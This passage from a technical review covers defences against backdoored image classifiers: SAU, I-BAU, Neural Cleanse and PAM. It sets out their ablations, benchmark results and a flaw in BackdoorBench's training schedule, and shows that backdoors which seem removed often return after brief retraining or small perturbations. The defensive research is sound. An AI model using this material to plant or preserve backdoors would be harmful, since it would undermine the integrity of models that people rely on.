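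The same comparison can narrow I-BAU's search. Wei and colleagues show that if the trigger is a fixed pattern added to every picture, counting only the errors that a single perturbation δ causes in both models still gives an upper bound on the backdoor risk. This bound is tighter than the one from counting all the errors δ causes.

### What the defender can actually compute

The sub-adversarial risk depends on the trigger and the target class, neither of which the defender knows. Without the trigger, the defender can't tell which pictures the trigger fails on in the poisoned model, so SAU treats every picture as if the trigger worked on it and counts only shared adversarial examples. Without the target class, the defender can't leave out the pictures that belong to it, so SAU includes them. This wastes some effort but does little harm, because if the trigger sends such a picture to the target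 class, the classification is correct. These pictures make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes.

All these risks are also hard to optimise directly because they are counts of errors. A small change in the weights usually leaves a count the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Wei and colleagues therefore replace the counts with smooth losses, one for generating shared adversarial examples and two for training on them.

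**Generating.** For each clean picture, PGD looks for the perturbation that maximises

0.01 · ½ [ −log p_true − log q_true ] − JS(p, q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the model under repair and the poisoned model give the altered picture. The bracket is large when both models consider the true class improbable. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In terms of the entropy H from the previous section, it is H((p + q)/2) − ½[H(p) + H(q)]. It is zero when the models agree completely and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

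The weight of 0.01 makes agreement count for much more than error. Suppose there are only two classes and each model always gives one of them a probability of 0.99. If only one model is wrong, the divergence lowers the score to about −0.61. If both are right, the score is close to zero. The score is highest, at about 0.05, when both are wrong.

**Unlearning.** Let ŷ be the class that the poisoned model gives the altered picture. If ŷ is wrong, SAU applies the unlikelihood loss to it, −log(1 − p_ŷ). If ŷ is correct, the loss is zero. The table compares this loss with adversarial training for three altered stop signs. In each case, the model under repair gives "speed limit" 0.85, "stop" 0.10 and "warning" 0.05:

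| Poisoned model's answer | SAU's unlearning loss | Adversarial training's loss |
|---|---|---|
| "speed limit" (same error) | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| "stop" (correct) | 0 | 2.30 |
| "warning" (different error) | 0.05 | 2.30 |

Adversarial training treats the three pictures alike because its loss depends only on the probability of "stop". SAU, by contrast, focuses almost entirely on the shared error.

SAU adds ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered pictures, with the same weight as the unlearning loss. This is the only term that pushes the model toward a class, so the objective doesn't directly reward the correct class on an altered picture.

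The whole procedure is then short:

1. Copy the poisoned model. Keep one copy fixed and repair the other.
2. For each batch of clean pictures, run five steps of PGD on the generating loss.
3. Update the weights of the model under repair with the unlearning loss and the clean-data loss.
4. Repeat for 20 to 100 passes over the clean data.

At the start, the model under repair is identical to the original, so they share every adversarial example. The divergence between them is zero for every picture, and the search behaves like ordinary PGD. SAU therefore begins with the same adversarial examples as adversarial training and differs only in the loss it applies to them. The search narrows later, as the model under repair moves away from the original and the two begin to make different errors.

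### A trigger larger than the limit

Wei and colleagues call the second premise mild because attackers want their triggers to be inconspicuous. Their main experiments let each pixel change by up to 0.2, which on a scale from 0 to 1 equals 51 of 255 brightness levels. The limit in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues was 8 levels.

WaNet, the warping attack, can exceed even this, because shifting an edge by a pixel or two can turn a dark pixel light. Its largest pixel change averages 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet the search typically can't reach the triggered picture, so the first inequality no longer holds. SAU failed there but succeeded on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the trigger.

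That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because SAU works against other triggers that break the premise. The BadNets trigger in these experiments is a small patch that replaces the pixels underneath, and a white patch on a dark corner changes them by nearly the full range. SAU still removed the backdoor. It also reduced WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 89.73% to 3.12% when Wei and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.1, well below the average size of the trigger. Perhaps a faint version of a trigger is enough to activate part of the backdoor, so that unlearning the faint version also weakens the full one. The proof doesn't cover this effect, which need not occur with every trigger.

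The simple remedy is to raise the limit on perturbation size. This makes the second premise more likely to hold, but it also allows more perturbations unrelated to the backdoor. Setlur and colleagues argue that a large enough change can also leave the correct label in doubt. Zeng and colleagues tested different limits for I-BAU on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, with a trigger of size 8.74 (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). They tried limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and also no limit beyond the valid range of pixel values. The limits above the trigger's size gave an effective defence, and large ones had little effect on clean accuracy, so they recommend a generous limit. But they also report that further training hardly affects clean accuracy on GTSRB, whereas CIFAR-10 models are sensitive to it, so GTSRB is a weak test of whether a large limit reduces clean accuracy.

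### A trigger that differs from picture to picture

I-BAU's premise fails for some attacks. Suppose a trigger brightens a certain region in five of ten pictures and darkens it in the other five, and the model responds only to the change assigned to each picture. The trigger fools the model on all ten, so the backdoor risk is 1. Any single perturbation fools it on at most five, so the risk that I-BAU is designed to reduce is at most 0.5 and is no longer an upper bound on the backdoor risk. Wei and colleagues' second premise can still hold, because it only requires each picture's own change to lie in S.

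I-BAU sometimes works on such attacks anyway. Zeng and colleagues tried it on the input-aware attack, in which a second network generates a different trigger for each picture, and ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.20% to 9.58%, about the rate of random guessing among ten classes. Wei and colleagues ran I-BAU against the same attack and measured an ASR of 63.36% when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data, but 7.63% when the attacker had poisoned 5%. The two groups used different settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A defender who can't measure ASR can't tell which of these outcomes has occurred.

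Separate perturbations avoid this problem, but they give the search far more freedom, so it finds many more errors unrelated to the trigger. I-BAU's way of filtering out these errors is no longer available, so SAU has to filter them through its comparison with the poisoned model.

### A backdoor that only partly works

If picture 5 in the ten-picture example resisted the trigger in the poisoned model, the sub-adversarial risk would rise to 0.5, because it would then count picture 5, which has an adversarial example but not a shared one. SAU can't detect that picture 5 resists the trigger, so it would still count only shared adversarial examples and give 0.4.

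The gap of 0.1 equals the share of pictures on which the trigger failed, and Wei and colleagues prove that the gap can never exceed this share. For a poisoned model with an ASR of 99%, the gap is at most one percentage point. But their BadNets model on GTSRB had an ASR of only 59.25%, so its gap could be nearly 41 points. Even if SAU removed every shared adversarial example, the argument would not rule out the trigger working on all the pictures on which it had failed before.

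For that to happen, the repair would have to create the backdoor on those pictures, because the model under repair starts as a copy of one in which the trigger fails on them. SAU's objective neither prevents nor encourages this. On GTSRB the final ASR was 0.01%. Wei and colleagues also tested SAU against attacks that make the model label each class as the next class. These attacks had an average ASR of 84.54% before any defence, and SAU still removed most of the backdoor.

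## Unlearning, adversarial training and fine-tuning compared on backdoored classifiers

SAU differs from adversarial training in two ways. It searches for shared adversarial examples instead of ordinary ones, and its loss lowers the probability of the wrong class instead of raising that of the correct one. Wei and colleagues tested the two changes separately, so their results give some idea of what each contributes.

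### Varying the examples and the loss

The experiment used PreAct-ResNet18, a mid-sized convolutional network, trained on Tiny ImageNet with a trigger in 10% of the training pictures. The three attacks were BadNets, which pastes a small patch over the picture; Blended, which mixes a fixed image into it at 20% strength; and LF ("low frequency"), which adds a smooth pattern. Wei and colleagues repaired the poisoned models in four ways, each for 20 passes over the clean data, and repeated every experiment five times. "Correct label" in the table means cross-entropy on the true class, so the last row is ordinary adversarial training. All figures are percentages.

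| Examples | Loss | BadNets ACC | BadNets ASR | Blended ACC | Blended ASR | LF ACC | LF ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 56.23 | 100.0 | 56.03 | 99.71 | 55.97 | 98.57 |
| Shared | Unlearning (SAU) | 50.60 | 0.27 | 51.47 | 0.02 | 51.31 | 0.72 |
| Shared | Correct label | 37.21 | 0.30 | 38.35 | 1.77 | 36.68 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary | Unlearning | 53.05 | 28.57 | 53.16 | 69.22 | 52.57 | 68.65 |
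| Ordinary | Correct label | 46.66 | 2.48 | 46.39 | 38.03 | 46.69 | 13.68 |

The choice of examples matters most for removing the backdoor. Averaged over the three attacks, switching from ordinary to shared examples cut ASR from 55.5% to 0.3% with the unlearning loss, and from 18.1% to 0.7% with the correct-label loss.

The choice of loss matters most for clean accuracy (ACC). With shared examples, the unlearning loss left ACC 13.7 points higher on average than the correct-label loss, and with ordinary examples the difference was 6.3 points.

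The unlearning loss is a poor replacement for the correct-label loss if the defender keeps the ordinary examples. Against the Blended attack, it left an attack success rate of 69.22%, compared with 38.03% for adversarial training. Changing only the loss in standard adversarial training would produce a more accurate model but leave more of the backdoor intact.

The accuracy figures call for some caution because SAU's loss includes cross-entropy on clean pictures, while standard adversarial training's does not. Wei and colleagues say only that the correct-label variants use the standard training step. If those variants had no clean-data term, its absence explains part of the accuracy gap.

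All four variants also used settings chosen for SAU, including its high limit on pixel changes. Learning the correct labels of such heavily altered pictures is hard, so adversarial training might lose less accuracy with a lower limit, though the search would then be more likely to miss the trigger.

With the correct-label loss, shared adversarial examples reduce accuracy by about 9 points more than ordinary ones do, which is hard to explain. Wei and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses to forcing a model to learn too many adversarial examples. But both variants generate one altered version of each clean picture, so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

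### Why the unlearning loss needs shared examples

Wei and colleagues don't explain why unlearning ordinary adversarial examples works so badly. SAU's formula suggests a possible reason, though nobody seems to have tested it. Its loss acts only on pictures that both the poisoned model and the model being repaired get wrong, whereas an ordinary PGD search targets only errors in the model being repaired.

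At the start, the poisoned model and the model under repair make the same errors, so the unlearning loss applies to all of them. After some updates, the search increasingly finds errors that only the model under repair makes. Suppose it produces 100 altered pictures that fool this model. The poisoned model classifies 60 of them correctly, gives a different wrong class for 25 and makes the same error on 15. Cross-entropy on the true class gives a strong training signal for all 100. The unlearning loss is zero for the 60 and usually small for the 25, so nearly all of its training signal comes from the 15 shared errors.

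Most of the remaining loss is then the cross-entropy on clean pictures, which is ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, because the combination of ordinary examples and unlearning loss had the highest ACC of the four variants on every attack. Counting how often the unlearning loss is zero during training would be an easy way to check the explanation.

The search for shared examples avoids the problem by rewarding agreement between the two models. It repeatedly finds errors that the model being repaired has inherited, including the backdoor.

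### Comparison with other defences

Wei and colleagues also compared SAU with existing defences. They took the attacks and most of the settings from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, and gave every defence the same amount of clean data. Two of the existing defences, fine-pruning and NAD (neural attention distillation), build on fine-tuning. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU train the model toward the correct label.

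The table shows the ASR remaining after each defence on PreAct-ResNet18 with 10% poisoning. The SIG attack adds a wave pattern to training pictures that already belong to the target class.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | NAD | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 95.03 | 57.13 | 2.14 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 99.92 | 99.26 | 97.69 | 99.92 | 13.99 | 6.14 |
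| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 98.26 | 0.04 | 1.68 | 0.76 | 63.36 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, LF | 99.28 | 98.97 | 47.83 | 1.41 | 21.83 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 98.27 | 26.20 | 10.66 | 98.27 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 100.0 | 99.99 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 98.31 | 0.53 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blended | 99.71 | 95.94 | 94.99 | 93.21 | 92.96 | 0.06 |
| Tiny ImageNet, input-aware | 98.85 | 62.92 | 1.86 | 0.09 | 56.12 | 0.33 |
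| Tiny ImageNet, LF | 98.57 | 95.25 | 50.49 | 85.56 | 88.04 | 0.97 |

SAU rarely has the best result in any row of the table, but it is the only defence that never fails. Each of the others left an ASR above 45% at least four times. Neural Cleanse tends to work almost perfectly or not at all, partly because it first tests the model for a backdoor and returns the model unchanged if it finds none, as it did with Blended and SIG on CIFAR-10.

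SAU seems to reduce clean accuracy only slightly. Its average clean accuracy over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 was 90.41%, compared with 91.04% for the undefended models, 90.57% for Neural Cleanse and 91.75% for fine-pruning.

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced SAU, and most of the competing defences used default settings, so the results probably favour SAU a little. SAU also failed in some of the paper's other tests. With 5% poisoning, it left an ASR of 44.27% for the LF attack on Tiny ImageNet, and 73.47% for the SIG attack on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, an older type of network.

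The loss of accuracy also depends on how many clean images the defender has. With 2,500 images, a repaired BadNets model on CIFAR-10 had an ACC of 90.24%. This fell to 83.04% with 500 images and 67.86% with 50. ASR stayed below 3% in all three cases, so a defender with very few images may remove the backdoor but lose much of the model's accuracy.

### Where the triggered pictures end up

Subtracting both ASR and R-ACC from 100% gives the share of triggered pictures that the purified model puts in a wrong class other than the attacker's. For SAU on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the results are:

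| Attack | ASR | R-ACC | Other wrong class | Error rate on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.53 | 88.81 | 9.66 | 10.69 |
| Blended | 6.14 | 64.89 | 28.97 | 9.04 |
| Input-aware | 1.27 | 88.54 | 10.19 | 8.41 |
| LF | 4.18 | 81.54 | 14.28 | 9.68 |
| SIG | 1.67 | 57.96 | 40.37 | 11.44 |
| SSBA | 1.79 | 85.83 | 12.38 | 9.16 |
| WaNet | 1.02 | 90.28 | 8.70 | 8.74 |

(SSBA uses a neural network to hide a different trigger in each picture.)

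For BadNets and WaNet, the purified model classifies triggered pictures about as well as unaltered ones. For Blended, it puts about 29% of triggered pictures in a wrong class other than the attacker's target, but gets only 9% of unaltered pictures wrong. The Blended trigger therefore still causes many errors, though most of them no longer serve the attacker.

I-BAU trains toward the correct label, yet by the same subtraction it left 33% of Blended pictures and 44% of SIG pictures in other wrong classes. These errors may therefore not be due to the unlearning loss, even though it contains no information about the correct class. Both triggers cover the whole picture, which may make it harder to recognise, so a model that never had a backdoor might misclassify some of these pictures too.

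The results for VGG19 are harder to explain this way, because a BadNets patch hides only a small part of the picture. On CIFAR-10, SAU cut the attack's ASR to 0.08%, but R-ACC was only 32.77%, so the model put about two thirds of the triggered pictures in other wrong classes. Neural Cleanse brought the same poisoned model to an ASR of 1.00% and an R-ACC of 88.01%. Against SIG, SAU reached an ASR of 0.11% but an R-ACC of only 10.82%, so 89% of the triggered pictures went to other wrong classes.

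VGG19 on the German traffic signs of GTSRB gives the most informative comparison, because three defences did equally well there on the usual measures. The figures are averages over six attacks:

| Defence | ACC | ASR | R-ACC | Other wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95.92 | 3.93 | 78.50 | 17.57 |
| I-BAU | 95.80 | 3.42 | 58.21 | 38.37 |
| SAU | 96.04 | 2.53 | 39.85 | 57.62 |

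SAU would rank first on ACC and ASR alone, but it restored the correct class half as often as Neural Cleanse. The two defences with a correct-label loss have higher R-ACC, as expected from the gradients of the losses. However, the three defences also train on different perturbations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The two-by-two experiment could have done so, but Wei and colleagues report only ACC and ASR for it.

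This difference matters for a road-sign classifier, because misclassifying a stop sign as a yield sign is a failure whether or not the attacker intended that label.

### The failure on WaNet

SAU failed outright only once in the main tests, against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where the trigger's largest pixel change averages 0.348 and SAU searches only for changes of up to 0.2.

The Blended trigger can't exceed the limit, because mixing in another image at 20% strength changes a pixel by 20% of the difference between the two images, which is at most 0.2. Warping can change a pixel by more than 0.2.

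The backdoor itself was not especially hard to remove, since Neural Cleanse cut its ASR from 99.49% to 0.23%, with an R-ACC of 51.63% and an ACC of 53.33%. Neural Cleanse's search doesn't cap the change to any single pixel, so its success is consistent with Wei and colleagues' view that SAU could not reach the trigger.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, an evaluation across many settings, found the same dependence in adversarial training. With common types of perturbation, adversarial training worked only against certain trigger patterns, and both the type and size of the perturbations mattered. The paper recommends looser limits on size and training on several types together. Wei and colleagues also suggest combining types, but as future work.

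### Adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data

These defences all start from a trained model and a set of clean images. An earlier paper by Weng, Lee and Wu, *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found that adversarially training a model from scratch on poisoned data can make the backdoor much stronger.

Their attack was deliberately weak. They added a small sticker to 5% of the training pictures, all from the target class, and left the labels alone. A model can learn to classify these pictures without paying any attention to the sticker. They then trained one network normally and another with PGD adversarial training, and measured how often the sticker sent test pictures to the target class:

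| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training otherwise worked as intended. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 0% to 48.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 90% to 79.3%.

Weng and colleagues explain the result by the features that each network uses. A normally trained network relies partly on faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Adversarial training makes these patterns useless, so the network relies more on features that survive the perturbations, such as a sticker. On CIFAR-10, the search for perturbations could change each pixel by only 8 brightness levels, too little to hide the sticker. Every poisoned picture also carried the target label, so learning the sticker helped the network predict that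 label.

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the paper (2020) questioned its framing as a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness. The reviewer saw a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and therefore learn triggers more readily when the poisoned pictures have correct labels. That seems right, because most of the evidence comes from attacks of this kind.

This is consistent with the results for SAU and I-BAU. Their clean training pictures never pair the trigger with the target class, so training does not reward the model for keeping the association. Their perturbation limits are also large enough to include many triggers. But the result means that adversarial training does not protect against poisoned training data in general.

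Weng and colleagues found one benefit of adversarial training for the defender. Neural Cleanse normally works poorly against complicated triggers, and after it was applied to a normally trained CIFAR-10 model, a watermark trigger still succeeded 39.3% of the time. In an adversarially trained model, the rate was 1.2%. However, the normally trained model had learned from mislabelled pictures and the adversarially trained model from correctly labelled ones, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

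### What the same defences do to a clean model

Papers on backdoor defences usually report how much clean accuracy the poisoned model lost and attribute the loss to removing the backdoor. To test this explanation, Xu, Xu and Zhu (*TARE*, October 2026) ran the same defences on models that had no backdoor.

For each poisoned model, they trained a "never-poisoned twin" with the same network, training schedule and random seed. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twin's training set contained ten poisoned pictures, and they used the twin only if the trigger's success rate stayed below 5%. Twins trained without any poisoned pictures gave results within 0.35 points of these. The accuracy that a twin loses to the defence is called the "tare", after the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted to find the weight of its contents.

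The table gives average losses in percentage points for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. Negative values are gains. The averages cover eleven seeds, except those for Neural Cleanse, which cover the eight seeds in which it removed the backdoor.

| Defence | Loss on the poisoned model | Loss on the never-poisoned twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
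| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU lowered the twins' accuracy almost twice as much as the poisoned models', although the twins had no backdoor to remove. The twins fell from 93.71% to about 91.0%, and the poisoned models fell from 91.65% to about 90.3%. SAU brought both to roughly the same accuracy, so the twins lost more because they had started 2.06 points higher.

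A defender with a poisoned model does lose the 1.39 points, but that loss doesn't isolate how removing the backdoor affects accuracy. Subtracting the twin's loss gives −1.31, which would suggest that removal improved accuracy. However, the purified model is 0.76 points behind the twin after the defence, which would suggest that removal reduced accuracy. Xu and colleagues report both figures and endorse neither, because the experiment can't show how much of the initial 2.06-point gap the defence would have closed anyway.

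Another defence in the test, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), picks out suspicious training pictures and makes the model forget them. It lowered the twins' scores by 33.2 points. A twin's training set has almost no poisoned pictures, so ABL was probably making the model forget ordinary, correctly labelled ones, and gradient ascent on such pictures tends to severely damage a model.

The twin's loss matters because a defender often doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor. Xu and colleagues weight the two losses by the probability of each case. If the chance of a backdoor is 10%, the expected loss is about 2.6 points for SAU (0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 1.39) and about 0.2 points for fine-tuning.

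Despite this advantage, fine-tuning often fails to remove the backdoor. In the same study, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD brought ASR down to 5% or less in all 33 runs against BadNets, but in only 1 of 69 runs against four other attacks, including Blended and LF. Even for BadNets, Wei and colleagues measured an ASR of 57.13% after fine-pruning, so a single figure from one of these tables should not be given too much weight.

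Xu and colleagues also found a fault in BackdoorBench that can make a defence seem to improve a model. Training normally reduces the step size η toward the end, which raises accuracy. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and input-aware), the first reduction is scheduled for the epoch when training stops, so it never takes effect. These models are under-trained, so almost any further training improves them.

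To confirm the cause, they changed only the schedule. With the original WaNet schedule, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the twins' accuracy by 1.84 points on average. With a schedule that reduces the step size, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. Giving BadNets the faulty WaNet schedule turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

This probably explains some of the gains in Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, since they took their attack settings from BackdoorBench. NAD appears to raise the input-aware model's accuracy from 90.67% to 93.18%, and SAU appears to raise it to 91.59%. The same problem also makes SAU's average accuracy loss across attacks look smaller than it would with properly trained models.

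The audit doesn't change the ranking of defences against any one attack, or the order of the four variants in the two-by-two experiment, because each comparison starts from the same poisoned model. But the four variants have not been compared with a matching model that was never poisoned, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy caused by the correct-label loss is related to removing a backdoor.

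## Whether the backdoor is removed or only suppressed

Two image classifiers could both have a clean accuracy of 92%, an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% and the same R-ACC, even if one was never poisoned and the other had a backdoor until a defence lowered its ASR. These measures cannot distinguish the two models, because they record only the outputs that a model gives with its present weights.

Models with equal outputs can still differ internally, as a small invented example shows. Suppose the trigger adds a·b to the score of the target class, where a is how strongly an early layer responds to the trigger and b is the strength of that layer's connection to the target class. In the poisoned model, a is 5 and b is 2. A defence lowers b to 0 but leaves a at 5. In a model that was never poisoned, b is also 0, but a is 0.1 because the early layer happens to respond faintly to the pattern. The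 trigger adds nothing to the score in either the defended model or the never-poisoned one.

Suppose both models are then trained for one step toward the target class, with a step size of 0.1. The gradient of the score with respect to b is a, so b rises to 0.5 in the purified model and to 0.01 in the never-poisoned model. The trigger now adds 2.5 to the target score in the purified model, which multiplies the odds of the target class by about 12. It adds 0.001 in the never-poisoned model.

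The relearning test uses this difference. Researchers briefly train the defended model on a small dataset that includes a few triggered pictures with the attacker's label, then measure ASR again. Any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned pictures, so they also need to give the same training to a control model that never had one. The faster the defended model relearns the backdoor compared with the control, the stronger the evidence that the backdoor was only suppressed.

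### Backdoors that return after brief training

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran this test on poisoned image classifiers repaired with five defences, including I-BAU. Each defence brought ASR down to a low level, but it rose again within a few passes over the new data. For two of the strongest defences, ASR returned to an average of roughly 82% after ANP, which prunes suspect neurons, and 85% after FST, a fine-tuning method. ASR stayed low in models that had never been poisoned.

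Models treated with "exact purification" also passed the test. In this reference method, the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered pictures with their true labels. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the models' average ASR was 1.34% before the test and 2.22% after it. By the definitions used here, exact purification is adversarial training with the real trigger as the perturbation, so cross-entropy on the true class can remove a backdoor well enough to pass the test without any away term.

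BTI-DBF, another of the five defences, also trains toward the true label but has to reconstruct the trigger, and models treated with it quickly relearned the backdoor. Min and colleagues conclude that current trigger reconstructions miss part of the backdoor.

Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing any weights, by adding small perturbations to triggered pictures. This raised ASR by 66 points on average in purified models, while ASR stayed low in never-poisoned models. However, an early version of the search for these perturbations fooled clean models as well, so they added a penalty for fooling an exactly purified model, which they used as a stand-in for a clean one. Some of the gap therefore comes from the design of the search, which makes the contrast weaker evidence than it looks.

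Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the relearning test to SAU and to harder attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. The table gives their averages, in percent, over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. PAM is a defence by Min and colleagues, and BI-BAU is Zhu and colleagues' new method.

| Defence | ACC | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
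|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 84.59 | 27.22 | 52.98 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |
| Exact purification | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |

Among the existing defences, SAU had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) before the test and the highest after it. Against BadNets, its ASR rose from 3.0% to 96.9%.

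Zhu and colleagues state that ASR rose above 80% in most cases for purified models, while clean models resisted. For BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU, this is true on Tiny ImageNet (24 of 30 cases) but not on CIFAR-10 (12 of 30), although the CIFAR-10 averages are still above 50%. Some of SAU's repairs lasted. With VGG19 on the German traffic signs, for example, its ASR for BadNets was 0.00% before the test and 0.01% after.

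Plain adversarial training did not do much better than SAU. Both usually leave a backdoor that a few poisoned pictures can bring back. When Zhu and colleagues tested adversarial training against BadNets, Refool, the input-aware attack and SSBA, the average ASR rose from 5.3% to 65.7%. For SAU against the same four attacks, the average rose from 3.9% to 81.9%. These figures come from separate experiments, so the difference may not mean much.

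### What a relearning test can miss

For Refool, an attack whose trigger looks like a reflection in a window, brief retraining raised ASR from 2.6% to 70.8% after exact purification, but only from 1.4% to 11.6% after BI-BAU. BI-BAU probably didn't remove more of the backdoor than exact purification, which trains on the real trigger. Almost any model may learn this trigger quickly, and BI-BAU may leave weights that are harder to change. Fast relearning is therefore good evidence of a leftover backdoor only if a suitable control relearns slowly, and slow relearning doesn't prove that the backdoor is completely gone.

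An alternative is to look inside the network. Zhu and colleagues used a score that compares how the neurons linked to the backdoor respond to triggered pictures in the purified, poisoned and clean models. By their formula, a clean model scores 0.12 and the poisoned model 0.88. The table sets this score beside the relearning results:

| Attack | SAU, neuron score | BI-BAU, neuron score | SAU, ASR after retraining | BI-BAU, ASR after retraining |
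|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.173 | 0.150 | 96.9 | 3.6 |
| Blended | 0.115 | 0.116 | 45.2 | 4.3 |
| WaNet | 0.177 | 0.176 | 96.1 | 12.8 |
| SSBA | 0.037 | 0.186 | 73.5 | 7.0 |

Zhu and colleagues cite BI-BAU's low scores as evidence that it removes the backdoor from the deeper layers. But SAU's scores are about as low, and much lower for SSBA, and backdoors still return after SAU. The score covers only the last ten convolutional layers, so what SAU leaves behind may be in earlier layers. It could also be in connections that currently have no effect on the neurons' responses, like the usable but disconnected early layer in the invented model.

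Both measurements need triggered pictures, so, like ASR, they can help researchers compare defences but can't help an ordinary defender check a particular model.

### Distance from the poisoned model

To look for an explanation, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the poisoned and purified models in different proportions and measured the ASR of each mixture. With ordinary defences, ASR exceeded 20% once the poisoned model supplied more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until the poisoned model supplied more than 80%. They infer that most defences stop at the first set of weights with a low ASR, and that these weights are still so close to the poisoned model's that a little training can restore the backdoor.

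Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) is designed to move the model further from the poisoned model. At each update, it takes a short step from the current weights back toward the poisoned model, where the backdoor is partly active again. It computes the gradient there, using clean pictures and pictures with a reconstructed trigger, all with their true labels, then applies this gradient to the current weights. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, ASR was 2.24% before the relearning test and 4.55% after. PAM reduced clean accuracy by about two points.

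This supports the explanation, since changing the distance changed the relearning. However, Zhu and colleagues found much more relearning after PAM than Min and colleagues did. Both groups tested PAM against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 and 10% poisoning. Min and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.73% before the relearning test and 1.47% after it, while Zhu and colleagues measured 0.00% before and 58.10% after. The two groups used different training and test settings, so a defence that passes one relearning test can fail another.

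### A definition of complete unlearning

Zhu and colleagues base their method on continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. A common problem in that field is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one. A defender can use this effect to make a model forget a backdoor.

They describe the history of a purified model as three tasks in sequence: the clean task of classifying ordinary pictures, the backdoor task of linking the trigger to the target class, and the unlearning task. In real poisoning, a model learns the first two tasks together, and in their experiment ASR peaked within the first five passes over the data, well before clean accuracy did. To justify treating these two tasks as sequential, they trained a CIFAR-10 model on them in both orders and found that clean accuracy and ASR were similar either way. However,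 they had to mix a few examples of the other task into each stage to limit interference, so the tasks are not fully independent.

Let f_c, f_b and f_u be the model's outputs after the clean, backdoor and unlearning tasks. Zhu and colleagues measure forgetting on a set of pictures by how much the outputs have changed since the clean task:

Δ = Σ (f_u(x) − f_c(x))²

Backdoor unlearning is complete when Δ is zero for both clean and triggered pictures, so that the purified model gives the same outputs as a model that learned only the clean task. This standard is stricter than a low ASR. It excludes repairs such as SAU's on VGG19, after which the model assigned most triggered pictures to other wrong classes.

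The definition still concerns outputs. In the invented example with a and b, the trigger didn't change either model's score, so the purified model could meet the definition and still relearn the backdoor in one step.

### The condition for achieving it

To find out what the unlearning task has to look like, Zhu and colleagues assume that a change in the weights θ changes the outputs in a simple, linear way:

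f_after(x) = f_before(x) + g(x) · (θ_after − θ_before)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and it stays fixed throughout training. This is a good approximation for extremely wide networks. The total change since the clean task is then the effect of the backdoor plus the effect of unlearning, and complete unlearning requires:

g(x) · (θ_b − θ_c) + g(x) · (θ_u − θ_b) = 0

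The backdoor part is zero for clean pictures, because a backdoor is assumed not to change the model's output on them. Unlearning must therefore also leave those outputs unchanged, while cancelling the backdoor's effect on triggered pictures. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the unlearning task should be parallel to the backdoor task but opposite in direction, and orthogonal (at right angles) to the clean task.

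They call this condition necessary, but their derivation only shows that it is sufficient. Suppose the trigger raises the target score by w₁ + w₂, and poisoning increased both weights from 0 to 1.5. Lowering each by 1.5 reverses the poisoning exactly. Lowering only w₁, by 3, also returns the sum to zero, so this change meets the definition without being parallel to the backdoor. However, it only suppresses the backdoor, because w₂ keeps its planted value and w₁ offsets it. The condition is useful because it rules out this simple form of suppression.

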